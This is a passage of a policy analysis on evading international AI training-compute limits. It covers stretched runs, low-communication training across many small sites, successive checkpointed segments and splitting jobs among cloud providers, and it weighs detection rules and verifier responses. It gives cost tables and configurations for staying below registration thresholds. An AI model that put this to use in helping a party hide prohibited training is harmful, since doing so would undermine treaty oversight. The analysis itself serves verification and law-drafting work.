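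Progress also comes in jumps. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* reports that the average performance per dollar of AI chips grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then about doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. During the slow period, a developer had little reason to wait for better hardware. Jumps in software can be larger. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer alone cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, which is almost five years of progress at 50% a year. After such a jump, a party halfway through a two-year run could abandon it, start again with the new method and finish in just over three months. Because nobody can plan for such a jump, the risk of one favors shorter runs.

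### Upgrading midway

A more serious objection is that a long run can change its methods partway through. Developers routinely save copies of a partly trained model, so they can stop, change something and resume. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *The longest training run* argued that an existing run could therefore benefit from new hardware and software almost as much as a new run would.

OpenAI has upgraded a model mid-run at scale. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2 over ten months. The developers changed the model or its training about once every two weeks, using tools they called "surgery" to carry over what it had learned. The system beat the world champions. As a reply in the LessWrong discussion points out, OpenAI then trained a new model from scratch with the final design, and it won 98%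 of its games against the old one after only 20% of the training. Upgrading had kept the first run going, but it used about five times the computation that the final methods required. This comparison understates what the second run required, since OpenAI arrived at the final design only by working through the first.

How much an upgrade saves depends on what has improved. A new chip with a different balance of memory and speed may suit a different model, and a new architecture may require restarting the run. New training data is easier to introduce partway. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares old and new models and datasets and finds, on a simple reading, that most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data. If so, a long run could add new data as it goes and gain much of the progress that would otherwise make it obsolete.

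Adapting the formula to the extreme case, in which every new method applies immediately and at no cost to the rest of the run, raises the best length from two years to a little over four at Rahman's treaty rates. Real upgrades would fall somewhere in between, so allowing for them lengthens the best run, though the risk of sudden breakthroughs shortens it.

### Failures and wear

Stretching a run does not change its expected number of hardware failures, because the run still uses the same number of chip-hours. Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, which Rahman converts to one failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the 10^26 FLOP run would have about 1,400 failures at any speed. That is 14 a day over 100 days, or two a day over two years, which a small staff could handle more easily.

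Permanent damage is a bigger problem for a secret site, because replacements are hard to buy unnoticed. In the worst case, if each of those failures destroyed a chip and the site replaced none, it would lose about 30% of its chips in 740 days, and the best run length would fall from 24 months to 21. Many real failures need only a repair or a restart, so wear does little to limit a two-year run.

### A state that wants a fixed capability

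The analysis so far assumes that the cheating party wants the best model it can get by a certain date. A state might instead want one particular capability, for instance in cyberattacks, and its run would not become obsolete if a rival later built a better model. But the state could still reach that capability sooner if it waited before starting the run.

By 1999, four decades of rapid progress in computing had made this problem familiar to scientists. That year, in a half-joking paper called *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues asked when an astronomer with a fixed budget should buy a computer for a calculation of fixed size. If performance per dollar doubles every 18 months, any calculation that would take less than 26 months on today's machine finishes soonest if it starts now. For a larger calculation, it is quicker to wait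 until the same budget buys a machine that could do it in 26 months. This threshold is 1/g for that rate of growth, so the state can also use the formula to decide when to start.

Suppose a state has 2,000 hidden H100s and wants to train a model that takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. If it starts now, training takes four years. If software improves by 50% a year, the state can instead wait 14 months and then train for 30 months. It would finish four months earlier, and others would have a year and a half less to detect the run while it is under way. With 4,000 chips, training takes two years, and the state would finish soonest by starting immediately.

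Waiting helps only if better methods arrive and the state can obtain them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the computation needed for modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000-fold over the period it studied. Improvements shared across the industry contributed only a factor of 7.5, however, and developers differed by up to 61-fold in how much computation they needed for the same capability. A state with poor methods might therefore gain far more by stealing or copying better ones than by stretching its run. It could also use distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model. MIRI's proposal would leave existing models in use, so distillation might remain possible under a ban on research.

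If the ban worked perfectly and such shortcuts were unavailable, the state would have no better software to wait for, so it could start immediately with the chips it had and keep going for as long as they lasted. At Meta's failure rate, half the chips would still be running after four years, even if every failure destroyed a chip and nobody replaced it.

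## Spreading one run over many small sites

Stretching a run over more time reduces the number of chips it needs, but they are still in one place, so one inspection or informant can expose the whole run. A cheating party can avoid this by spreading the chips over many small sites, or nodes, that train the same model. Under MIRI's proposal, a site with no more than 16 H100-equivalents doesn't need to be registered if it works alone, so an inspector who finds one node has found hardware that anyone may own. Slow connections used to make training across sites impractical. Newer training methods need far less communication, but how much they help a cheating party depends mainly on the size of the run.

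### Why training normally needs fast links

Developers usually train a large model on many groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model. In each step, every group processes different text and calculates a gradient, which is a list of the small changes to each parameter that would reduce the model's error. The groups then average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. In every step, each group therefore has to send and receive a number for every parameter.

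Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to exchange gradients over a home connection during a large training run. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, sending one set of gradients and receiving another takes eight days at 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed. The run had about 235,000 steps, so doing this at every step would take 5,000 years. Servers in a modern data center exchange data at 400 gigabits a second or more, which is thousands of times faster.

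Large companies have trained single models across several data centers. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters at two sites about 1,000 kilometers apart and kept over 96% of the speed it had reached with the same number of chips at one site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained this way. But these projects join a few large sites over very fast connections, which helps a company that can't get enough power in one place. A party hiding in small buildings would have to use the ordinary internet.

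### Training with rare exchanges

In low-communication training, copies of a model train separately and diverge between exchanges. In the simplest version, local SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting parameters in small steps), each copy takes a number of steps alone, and then the copies average their parameters. With 100 steps between exchanges, the nodes communicate a hundredth as often as they would if they exchanged after every step.

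DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, improves how the copies are combined. After its solo steps, each node calculates how its parameters have changed since the last exchange. The nodes average these changes, called pseudo-gradients, and apply the result to the shared model as one large step. According to Epoch AI, nodes in the original experiments could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance.

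Two later versions reduce the time nodes spend waiting. In Streaming DiLoCo (2025), the nodes exchange one part of the model at a time and keep training while the data travels. Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) combines the updates as soon as enough nodes have sent theirs, without waiting for the rest, so a run can mix different types of chips and continue when some of them fail. The run could also continue after a verifier closed one of the sites.

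All these methods get less efficient as nodes are added, because copies of the model that train on different text move toward different solutions. Rahman explains that averaging two such copies may produce a model that makes more errors than either one. Using measurements by Google researchers, Epoch AI calculates that going from one node to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that trend continued to 10,000 nodes, a run would need six times as many operations as in a single data center. Larger models lose less efficiency. When Google's measurements appeared, Jack Clark wrote in Import AI (2025) that this kind of training would change much of AI policy if it matured.

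### The largest runs so far

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that volunteers trained over the internet on 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Rahman puts its training compute at 4.8×10^23 FLOP and calls it the largest published DiLoCo-type run. On average, 17 participants contributed at any time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and at least 70 took part overall.

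The nodes repeatedly trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5% of the time computing. Each node sent only the largest changes, about one in 64, rounded to two bits, and added the remainder to later updates. This compression made each exchange at least 146 times smaller. The nodes also took 30 steps between exchanges, which brought total traffic to more than 4,000 times below that of ordinary training.

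The finished model is about as good as Meta's 2023 model, LLaMA-2-70B. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's model, and 80.6% against 84.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Meta trained on almost twice as many tokens. The data and training recipes also differed, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, so we can't tell from this comparison how much computation the slow links wasted.

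Two later projects were smaller. *Agora* (2026) reports a run that was open to the public for most of its six weeks in May and June 2026. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes a test that used a larger model than Covenant's and divided each copy among 16 single chips in different places. The test reached about 65% of the speed of chips in one data center but stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens. It showed that the system worked but was far too short to produce a useful model.

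| Run | Parameters | Training compute | Share of MIRI's 10^24 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6×10^22 FLOP | 6% |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 4.8×10^23 FLOP | 48% |
| Pluralis-8B, in *Agora* (June 2026) | 8 billion | 3.1×10^22 FLOP | 3% |
| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion | 7×10^20 FLOP | 0.07% |

None of these runs would have crossed the strictest proposed training limit. Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the computation used in the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At the 20-fold rate, an internet run would have passed 10^24 FLOP about three months after Covenant-72B, but neither of the later projects came close to that amount.

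Covenant-72B is also an imperfect example of a secret run. Each of its nodes had eight B200s, equal to about 18 H100s, so MIRI's proposal would have required every node to be registered. The project also coordinated its volunteers through a public blockchain, which any verifier could have watched. Kryś and colleagues call such projects "decentralized" because many independent parties contribute, and use "distributed" for a run in which one party controls all the sites. Decentralized projects may be hard to shut down, but they are easy to notice. A secret run would have to be distributed, with the cheating party supplying all the chips itself.

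### The cost of staying below the registration limit

Rahman's simulator estimates what such a party would have to spend. It assumes that each node has at most 16 H100-equivalents and a 100 Mbps internet connection, and that the run lasts 740 days, Rahman's estimate of the longest run worth doing under a treaty. It then looks for the cheapest hardware that reaches a given amount of training. The calculation has two steps:

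local-equivalent compute = operations performed × η

quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × χ

The first line converts the operations that the scattered chips perform into the number that a single data center would need for the same training. The efficiency η is the product of four factors:

| Factor | Source of the loss | Rahman's value |
|---|---|---|
| η_H | Copies drift apart between exchanges | 0.90 to 0.98 |
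| η_comp | Compression makes updates less accurate | 0.99 at 150-fold compression |
| η_rep | Averaging many copies is less effective than training one | 0.15 to 0.90 |
| η_act | Nodes that share one copy must compress the data they pass along | 1 if every node holds a full copy |

The first factor falls slowly as exchanges become rarer. Rahman models it as 1 − α × log10(H), where H is the number of steps between exchanges and α shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so exchanging every 50 steps wastes about 9% of the computation. The number of copies matters much more, and η_rep accounts for the largest loss in most of Rahman's scenarios.

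The factor χ in the second line of the calculation accounts for the limited memory of small nodes. A node that trains a full copy of the model must have enough memory to hold it, so small nodes can only train small models. For a given amount of computation, training works best at about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal after a DeepMind model. A small model trained for two years on a large network far exceeds that ratio, and each further token improves it less. If χ is 0.5, a run at the optimal ratio could have produced an equally good model with half the computation.

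Rahman's results show how quickly these losses add up:

| Target (local-equivalent compute) | Nodes | Hardware cost | η | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 0.80 | 1.3×10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 3.3×10^24 | 7 | $6.3 million | 0.60 | 3.3×10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 0.37 | 6.4×10^24 |
| GPT-4, 2.1×10^25 | 101 | $91 million | 0.26 | 7.8×10^24 |
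| Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8×10^25 | 625 | $441 million | 0.15 | 1.2×10^25 |
| GPT-5, 6.6×10^25 | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 0.42 | 1.9×10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 0.39 | 2.1×10^25 |

The first row is the most worrying for MIRI's proposal. With 8-bit numbers, about 20 H100s in one room could reach 10^24 FLOP in 740 days, and that is only four chips over the registration limit of 16. Two nodes of 16 H100s each could also reach 10^24 FLOP, and neither would exceed the limit. They would still legally be one cluster, but a verifier would have to work out that they belonged together. By the same arithmetic, finishing in six months would take about nine nodes and $7 million.

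Most of the money spent on the largest run in the table is wasted. The 10^26 run costs about 120 times as much as the 10^25 run but provides only 3.3 times the quality-adjusted compute. For $3.8 billion, the party would get a model about as good as one that a single, well-planned data center could train with 2.1×10^25 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Rahman considers quality-adjusted compute too harsh a measure for modest overtraining, because developers often overtrain small models on purpose to make them cheaper to use. But the largest run uses 51 times the optimal amount of text for its model's size, well beyond normal practice.

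The inefficiency doesn't help the party legally, because wasted operations also count toward a total-compute threshold. By Rahman's definitions, the 10^25 run involves about 2.7×10^25 operations, so a scattered run that crosses a given limit produces a weaker model than a concentrated run that crosses the same limit.

### What splitting gains over stretching

A node of 16 H100s draws about 21 kilowatts, as much as 17 average American homes. The smallest sites that analysts have reliably recognized in satellite images draw nearly 500 times as much, and no known satellite could pick out a single node. But a party willing to train for two years may not need to split the run. Using 8-bit numbers, about 2,000 H100s at a single site could complete the 10^26 run in 740 days. They would draw 2.6 megawatts, which is also less than the smallest sites analysts have reliably recognized.

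Spreading the run over many small sites takes about 75,000 chips, 38 times as many as running it at one site, and draws 98 megawatts. A party that could hide 2,000 chips in one building would have little reason to buy 75,000 and hide them in 4,706 buildings. It would mainly gain deniability, and it would have to make far more purchases and employ far more staff.

Scattering the chips is more attractive for smaller runs. At 10^25 FLOP, Rahman finds that it raises the cost from about $10 million to $31 million. A state could easily afford the difference, and so could many companies.

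### Which of the results are reliable

The scaling experiments behind the simulator's main efficiency factors used models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies. Rahman's scenarios exceed those limits by 10 to 300 times in model size and by up to 250 times in the number of copies. The extrapolation matters least for the 10^24 run, which needs only two nodes and a model with 91 billion parameters. Covenant-72B trained a model almost that large on many more nodes, with about half the computation, so this result is close to what volunteers have already done. The 10^25 run, with 34 nodes, is a moderate step further, and the 10^26 run is far outside anything tested.

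Rahman estimates larger efficiency losses than Epoch AI's simple trend implies. With 34 nodes, the trend implies that a run needs twice as many operations as it would in a single data center, while Rahman's figure is 2.7 times. With 625 nodes, the figures are 3.5 and 6.6 times. Real projects have done better than Rahman first expected. Rahman originally assumed in the simulator that nodes could compress their updates 16-fold, then raised this to 150-fold after Covenant-72B.

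The simulator also favors the cheating party by assuming that all nodes finish each round at the same time and that the party has enough good text to train on. Rahman says that the largest runs would need tens of trillions of different tokens, more than developers have managed to collect from the open web. At the published overtraining ratio of 51 times the optimum, a model with 180 billion parameters would need even more, about 180 trillion tokens. FineWeb, one of the largest public collections of web text, has 15 trillion. The party would have to reuse its text many times, with less benefit each time, so even 2.1×10^25 probably overestimates what the 10^26 run would be worth.

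The two largest results also contain a discrepancy. Multiplying the number of chips by their 8-bit or 16-bit speed, 740 days, 40% utilization and η gives Rahman's compute figures almost exactly for the first five rows of the table, but 15 times the listed figures for the last two. The 4,706 nodes should deliver about 1.5×10^27 FLOP of local-equivalent compute, but Rahman lists 10^26.

The gap is unexplained, but slow connections are a likely cause. In both of these scenarios, pairs of nodes share each copy of the model and exchange data much more often, so their chips may spend most of the time waiting. Rahman's scenario for 10^25 FLOP over 10 Mbps connections has the same arrangement, and the gap grows to about 106-fold. If waiting is the reason, connections faster than the assumed 100 Mbps could greatly reduce the $3.8 billion figure. A verifier should therefore not rely on cost alone to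 prevent a run of that size.

### A limit on memory

MIRI's original definition of a covered cluster was based only on computing speed. Some chips have much more memory relative to their speed than an H100, so a node of them can stay below 16 H100-equivalents while holding 4,000 gigabytes (GB), over three times the memory of 16 H100s. The extra memory allows the node to train a larger and better-balanced model. Rahman found that several of the cheapest networks used such nodes.

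MIRI's April 2026 amendment also requires registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, which is the amount in 16 H100s. This limit reduces the largest model that fits in an unregistered node from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A party must then either overtrain a small model or split each copy of a larger one across several nodes, which wastes time and accuracy. Rahman estimates that the party would need about five times as many nodes for a model of the same quality, and that a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about 50% more. MIRI had said in April that the cost would nearly double.

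The extra nodes probably matter more than the extra cost, because each one adds people and purchases that could expose the run. The rule would also cause little trouble for others, since an ordinary eight-chip H100 server has 640 GB of memory.

But the limit does not affect the cheapest violation, because Rahman's two-node network for 10^24 FLOP already has exactly 1,280 GB per node. The 4,706-node network for 10^26 FLOP does too, so the amendment raises costs mainly for runs in between. *Orion-100B* suggests that dividing a model among sites may also become less of a handicap. However, Cruz used connections about ten times as fast as those in Rahman's main scenarios and trained too briefly to show any effect on quality.

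### Limiting and monitoring connections

Since the whole method depends on exchanging data, a verifier might try to restrict the connections. Rahman's estimates for a 10^25 FLOP run show that speed makes a large difference:

| Connection speed | Hardware cost of a 10^25 FLOP run |
|---|---|
| 10 Mbps | $2.8 billion |
| 30 Mbps | $119 million |
| 100 Mbps | $31 million |
| 1,000 Mbps | $13 million |

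However, governments would have to hold everyone's internet connections far below today's speeds to push the cost into the billions. The average American connection uploads at 57 Mbps and downloads at 310 Mbps. Rahman rejects such a cap as politically unacceptable and expects a state could get around it anyway. Watching internet traffic for signs of training looks even less useful, because most traffic is encrypted and each node sends and receives no more than a household connection can carry.

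Monitoring works better inside a data center that the verifier can already inspect. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) compared the network traffic of training and inference (the ordinary use of a finished model) on two servers with two chips each. Training sent about a gigabyte a second or more between the servers, while text inference averaged around 10 kilobytes a second. DiLoCo reduced the total traffic of a training run from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which an alarm set at one megabyte a second caught.

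A fixed cap at that level would also be hard to get around by stretching the run. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect a reasonable limit to slow training about 100-fold, which would turn a three-month run into a 25-year one. Their test was very small, though, and the owner of the servers could have falsified the readings, because the monitoring was ordinary software running on those servers. A secure version would make it harder to hide a scattered run on registered chips, but not on chips the verifier doesn't know exist.

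In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from the successful ones. Separate nodes can do most of the generating with little communication, so reinforcement learning tolerates slow links better than the initial training on text does. A limit designed around initial training may therefore miss reinforcement learning runs.

### Whether distributed training defeats compute limits

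Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reports that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing, think fears about decentralized training are overstated. It argues that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across many locations, and that governments can track what those companies buy. Cloud providers also know which customers rent large amounts. Anyone building in secret would need scarce chips and sites, as well as fiber-optic cables that others would notice being laid.

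The point about cables no longer holds up well, at least for smaller runs. When the article appeared, the largest DiLoCo model it could cite had 10 billion parameters. Covenant-72B, which is about seven times that size, has since been trained over ordinary internet connections.

The argument about money and chips is stronger, but it depends on where the limit is set. Heim and Pilz were discussing frontier models, and Rahman's figures mostly support them at that scale. Even a 10^26 FLOP run, a fifth of Grok 4's total, needs about 75,000 chips when spread over small nodes, and a purchase of that size is hard to hide. But 32 chips are enough to break a treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP, and thousands of organizations could afford that many. MIRI describes the costs in Rahman's study as unappealing but not prohibitive, which is fair for runs in the middle of the range but overstates how much the costs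 would deter the smallest ones.

Renting creates a further weakness because a customer can divide a run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a small job. Kryś and colleagues warn of this as "compute structuring", a term that recalls the practice of splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written when the US government was considering identity checks for large cloud customers, objects that customers can use any published cutoff to work out how small to keep each part. Transformer's answer is that providers should share information about their customers. Kryś and colleagues also consider this necessary, but they think work on such checks is moving too slowly.

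The two sides agree more than their articles' titles suggest. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain useful, because low-communication training changes how developers can use chips without reducing the number they need. In Rahman's model, splitting a run increases that number, which makes a register of all chips more effective against it. Rahman concludes that limits on computing can still work if governments combine the register with informants and inspections. The two sides disagree mainly over whether governments can rely on the size of data centers, and for runs near 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, governments can't.

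A treaty would also weaken Transformer's reassuring argument that secret training will get harder because future models will need more computation. A ban would stop that growth, while any further software progress would reduce the computation a secret run needs. Even at Rahman's rate of 50% a year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in less than six years. The hardware for a hidden network would then cost about $1.6 million instead of $31 million, even if chip prices never fell.

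## Dividing a run into successive segments

Training at many small sites at once wastes computation. A party can avoid this waste by training at one site at a time, in successive segments that each look like a small run. This does little to hide chips the party owns, but it can evade laws or cloud provider checks that apply to each job separately.

### Checkpoints and pauses

Developers save checkpoints, copies from which they can resume a training run, because one hardware failure could otherwise destroy months of work. A checkpoint contains the model's parameters, some running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter, and a record of which data the model has already seen. At a typical 12 bytes per parameter, a 100-billion-parameter model's checkpoint is 1.2 terabytes, which fits on one large disk. Training can therefore stop at one site and resume at another weeks later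 with almost no loss.

Checkpoints also limit what a verifier gains by closing a site. Suppose inspectors find the 8,000-chip site from the earlier 10^26 FLOP example nine months into its one-year run and seize all the hardware. If the party has kept an up-to-date checkpoint elsewhere, it keeps three-quarters of the work, and 2,000 other chips could finish the model in another year. Evidence is therefore much less useful late in a run than early, even if the model is unfinished.

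A party can also pause a run without moving it. The table compares the one-year run with two ways of spreading the same work over two years:

| | 8,000 chips, all the time | 8,000 chips, half the time | 4,000 chips, all the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Power while training | 10.4 MW | 10.4 MW | 5.2 MW |
| Average power | 10.4 MW | 5.2 MW | 5.2 MW |
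| Chip-months of training | 96,000 | 96,000 | 96,000 |
| Chip-months of hiding | 96,000 | 192,000 | 96,000 |

Pausing halves the average power, but the site still needs cooling units and a grid connection for 10.4 MW. Landsat would pass over it 46 times, and the chips would be running during about 23 of those passes, as many as in the one-year run. The building would appear cold in the other passes, and switching between hot and cold may look stranger than always being warm.

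The party must also keep its chips and staff secret for twice as long. With the 3% monthly chance of exposure from the earlier invented example, the risk of exposure before the run ends rises from 31% to 52%. If the party accepts a two-year run, it would do better to buy half as many chips and run them without pausing. The risk would still be 52%, but the run would cost half as much and its peak power draw would be halved.

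Using a different building for each segment is no better. If the party used four buildings for three months each, it would need either 32,000 chips or three secret moves of 1,000 servers. Each building would be active only briefly, which helps against slow inspectors, but informants would have more purchases or moves to notice.

Pausing makes more sense if the chips also have legitimate work. A company could use a publicly known data center to serve its customers by day and train a prohibited model at night. It would have no chips to hide, and its power use would stay fairly steady. To catch it, a verifier would have to find out what the chips were doing.

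### Payments below the reporting limit

The term "compute structuring", for dividing runs among cloud providers, comes from a problem in banking. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers with money to hide make several smaller deposits. The bank must therefore treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day. Banks must also report suspicious patterns involving smaller sums, and splitting transactions to avoid a report is a crime even if the money was honestly earned.

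A training limit needs the same kind of rule, but with a much longer window than the one business day that suits cash. It would have to add up jobs over the longest run worth doing, which could be two years or more under a treaty. Investigators could link training segments more easily than deposits, which may have only the depositor in common. Each segment starts from the previous one's checkpoint, so anyone who obtained two checkpoints could probably show that they belonged to the same model. However, a cloud provider may not know whether a customer is training a model at all, whereas a bank knows how much money it has received.

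Banks also add up only the transactions they can see. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the same weakness in computing. A provider can fairly easily recognize a run that a customer has spread across its data centers, but several providers would have to combine their records to recognize a run split among them. The study argues that a customer would need more than ten providers to stay below the reporting limit, and that finding that many with enough capacity without being noticed would be very hard.

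That is reassuring for the largest runs, but less so for successive segments, which need only one provider at a time, or for a low limit such as MIRI's. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 320 H100s for three months, and far more companies can rent out 320 chips than 32,000. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller, who considers AI computing "just distributed computing" and thinks that governing it would require unrealistic control over all such infrastructure. His objection goes too far for a 10^26 FLOP run, since a regulator would need records only from companies that rent out AI chips by the thousand, but it becomes more persuasive as the limit falls.

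### How laws add up training

*The Closing Window* points out that training limits work only if models trained below them are harmless. If a law counts each segment separately, a developer can stay below the limit in every segment and still end up with a model whose total training far exceeds it.

The American executive order of 2023, since revoked, left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward its limit of 10^26 FLOP, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller, specialized set of data. A developer could have stopped just below the limit and called all later training fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original computation, because they find a statistically significant performance gain of about 2%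 at 14.4%. But unless the law also added up the rounds of fine-tuning, five rounds of 14% could add 70% to the original computation without any of it counting toward the limit. Pistillo and Villalobos also warn about model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. They estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the computation, so a total that ignores the saving would understate what the model can do.

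The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) close most of these gaps. They treat a model as the same model from the start of its first large training run until the end of its use. Any later training by the developer, or on the developer's behalf, adds to the model's total computation. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer can calculate each period separately and add up the results, so pauses and moves don't change the total. The total includes the computation used to generate private training data, even data the developer discarded. It excludes evaluations, failed experiments and the training of any larger model used for distillation.

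Developers must also estimate the total before they begin, track it if the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that they will exceed that threshold. The guidelines are not binding, but they describe how the Commission intends to enforce the AI Act. The Commission has had the power to impose fines since August 2026.

The guidelines are weaker when a model changes hands. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.9×10^24. The total is 1.19×10^25 FLOP, but by this test neither company would have to notify the Commission. If the second company was secretly working for the first, their combined computation would count, but the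 Commission would have to discover the connection.

*California SB 53* (2025) also counts the compute from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes toward the original run's total. It applies to anyone who has begun training and intends to exceed 10^26 FLOP, so a developer can't put off its duties by starting with a small segment. It is less clear whether a developer who builds on another company's model must count that company's run.

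MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training resembles one in California's vetoed SB 1047, which set a limit of 3×10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning models already above 10^26. A treaty needs a separate limit of this kind because DeepSeek-V3 is already over MIRI's main limit of 10^24. If that limit applied to all training over a model's lifetime, nobody could legally train DeepSeek-V3 any further, even to correct a fault.

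Both of MIRI's limits apply to a run, which Scher and colleagues define as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters. The definition leaves unclear whether a process that stops and resumes is one run or two. Read literally, it might allow ten post-training runs of 9×10^22 FLOP each, which together come to nine times the post-training limit of 10^23. Other provisions would make this hard to do unnoticed. Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would receive the code and data and could see that each run began where the last had ended. A party that kept every segment below 10^22 FLOP would need more than 100 segments to exceed 10^24. Drafters could still easily remove the ambiguity by applying the post-training limit to the total further training a model receives.

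### Finding segments on rented chips

These definitions tell honest developers what to report. To catch a dishonest one, somebody has to find the segments and connect them. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way for cloud providers to do this. They distinguish three forms of structuring:

- Sequential jobs each start from the checkpoint of the previous one, perhaps under another account or with another provider.
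- Disaggregated jobs train copies of the model simultaneously and exchange updates.
- Masked jobs look like something else, such as the use of a finished model or a weather simulation.

Seferis and Fist consider sequential jobs the simplest and cheapest form, because only the logistics differ from an ordinary run.

In Seferis and Fist's method, the provider first measures each job's total operations, its operations per second and the speed of the connections between its machines. A job counts as training if it exceeds the thresholds for all three or if the customer declares it to be training. A job that exceeds only one or two is "potentially training", and the provider excludes any job that exceeds none. The threshold for total operations has to be far below the legal limit so that the provider doesn't exclude small segments. For a limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold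 of 10^24.

The method next takes all of a customer's remaining jobs and checks every period between the first start and the last finish. It adds up jobs that follow one another, jobs that run in parallel and exchange a lot of data, and combinations of the two. If the total or the combined speed is too high, inspectors examine the jobs more closely.

The speed limit matters most for detection lag. Seferis and Fist expect to slow a forbidden run, not make it impossible. They assume that developers want to finish within about 18 months, and they would set the limit so low that the run would take three years or more, by which time the field would have moved on. A three-year run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 2,700 H100s at 40% utilization.

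Suppose a customer divides such a run into 12 monthly jobs with different providers, using 8,000 H100s each time. The combined total reaches 10^26 only at the end of the twelfth month, when the model is finished. The speed limit would expose the run as soon as the first job was reported, because 8,000 chips are far more than 2,700. Pausing between jobs wouldn't help, since the method is also applied to the periods when the chips are running. Under a legal limit of 10^24, the total alone would expose the same run after four days, plus the time the providers took to report.

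Seferis and Fist support their method by argument and have not tried it on real cloud records. It rests on five assumptions, and some are much safer than others:

| Assumption | How well it holds |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten providers can handle frontier training | Plausible at 10^26 FLOP, but not at 10^24 |
| Providers can record hardware, duration, data traffic and energy without reading customers' code or data | Largely true today |
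| Providers know who their customers are | True of names and payment details, less so of who is behind a company |
| Providers report large jobs to one another or to a regulator | Only partly in place |
| Customers want to finish within about 18 months | Reasonable in an open race, doubtful under a treaty |

Sharing data between providers is mainly a political problem. Providers already collect most of what the method needs and could replace customers' names with code numbers, but the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a common system. Without one, a customer could switch providers for each segment, so no provider would see more than one.

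Even full sharing would not be enough if a party rented chips through several companies, because the method adds up jobs by customer and the segments would appear to belong to unrelated customers. Jobs that run simultaneously have to exchange data, and Seferis and Fist expect the regular timing of those exchanges to reveal a run. Kryś and colleagues think a customer could disguise the pattern, and they point out that INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Successive jobs need to pass on just one checkpoint each, which might not stand out because many ordinary customers also move large files in and out. Providers would therefore have to find out who ultimately controls and pays for each account, as banks try to do.

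The assumption about time fails in the situation where a verifier would want to use the method. At Rahman's treaty rates, forcing the party to take three years instead of the optimal two would reduce its effective compute by only 8%. To reduce it by 59%, the speed limit would have to stretch the run to six years. A 10^26 FLOP run would take that long on about 1,300 H100s. The extra time would still help the verifier, but through other detection methods rather than through the model becoming obsolete.

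If the legal limit is low, the problem is instead too many suspects. At a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a three-year run needs only 27 H100s, so the speed limit would flag every customer who rented more than that. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect few companies to train at the frontier. But a limit this low could produce thousands of suspects, most of them using finished models or doing scientific work, and inspectors would need a quick way to tell which were training.

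### Recognizing training from a chip's readings

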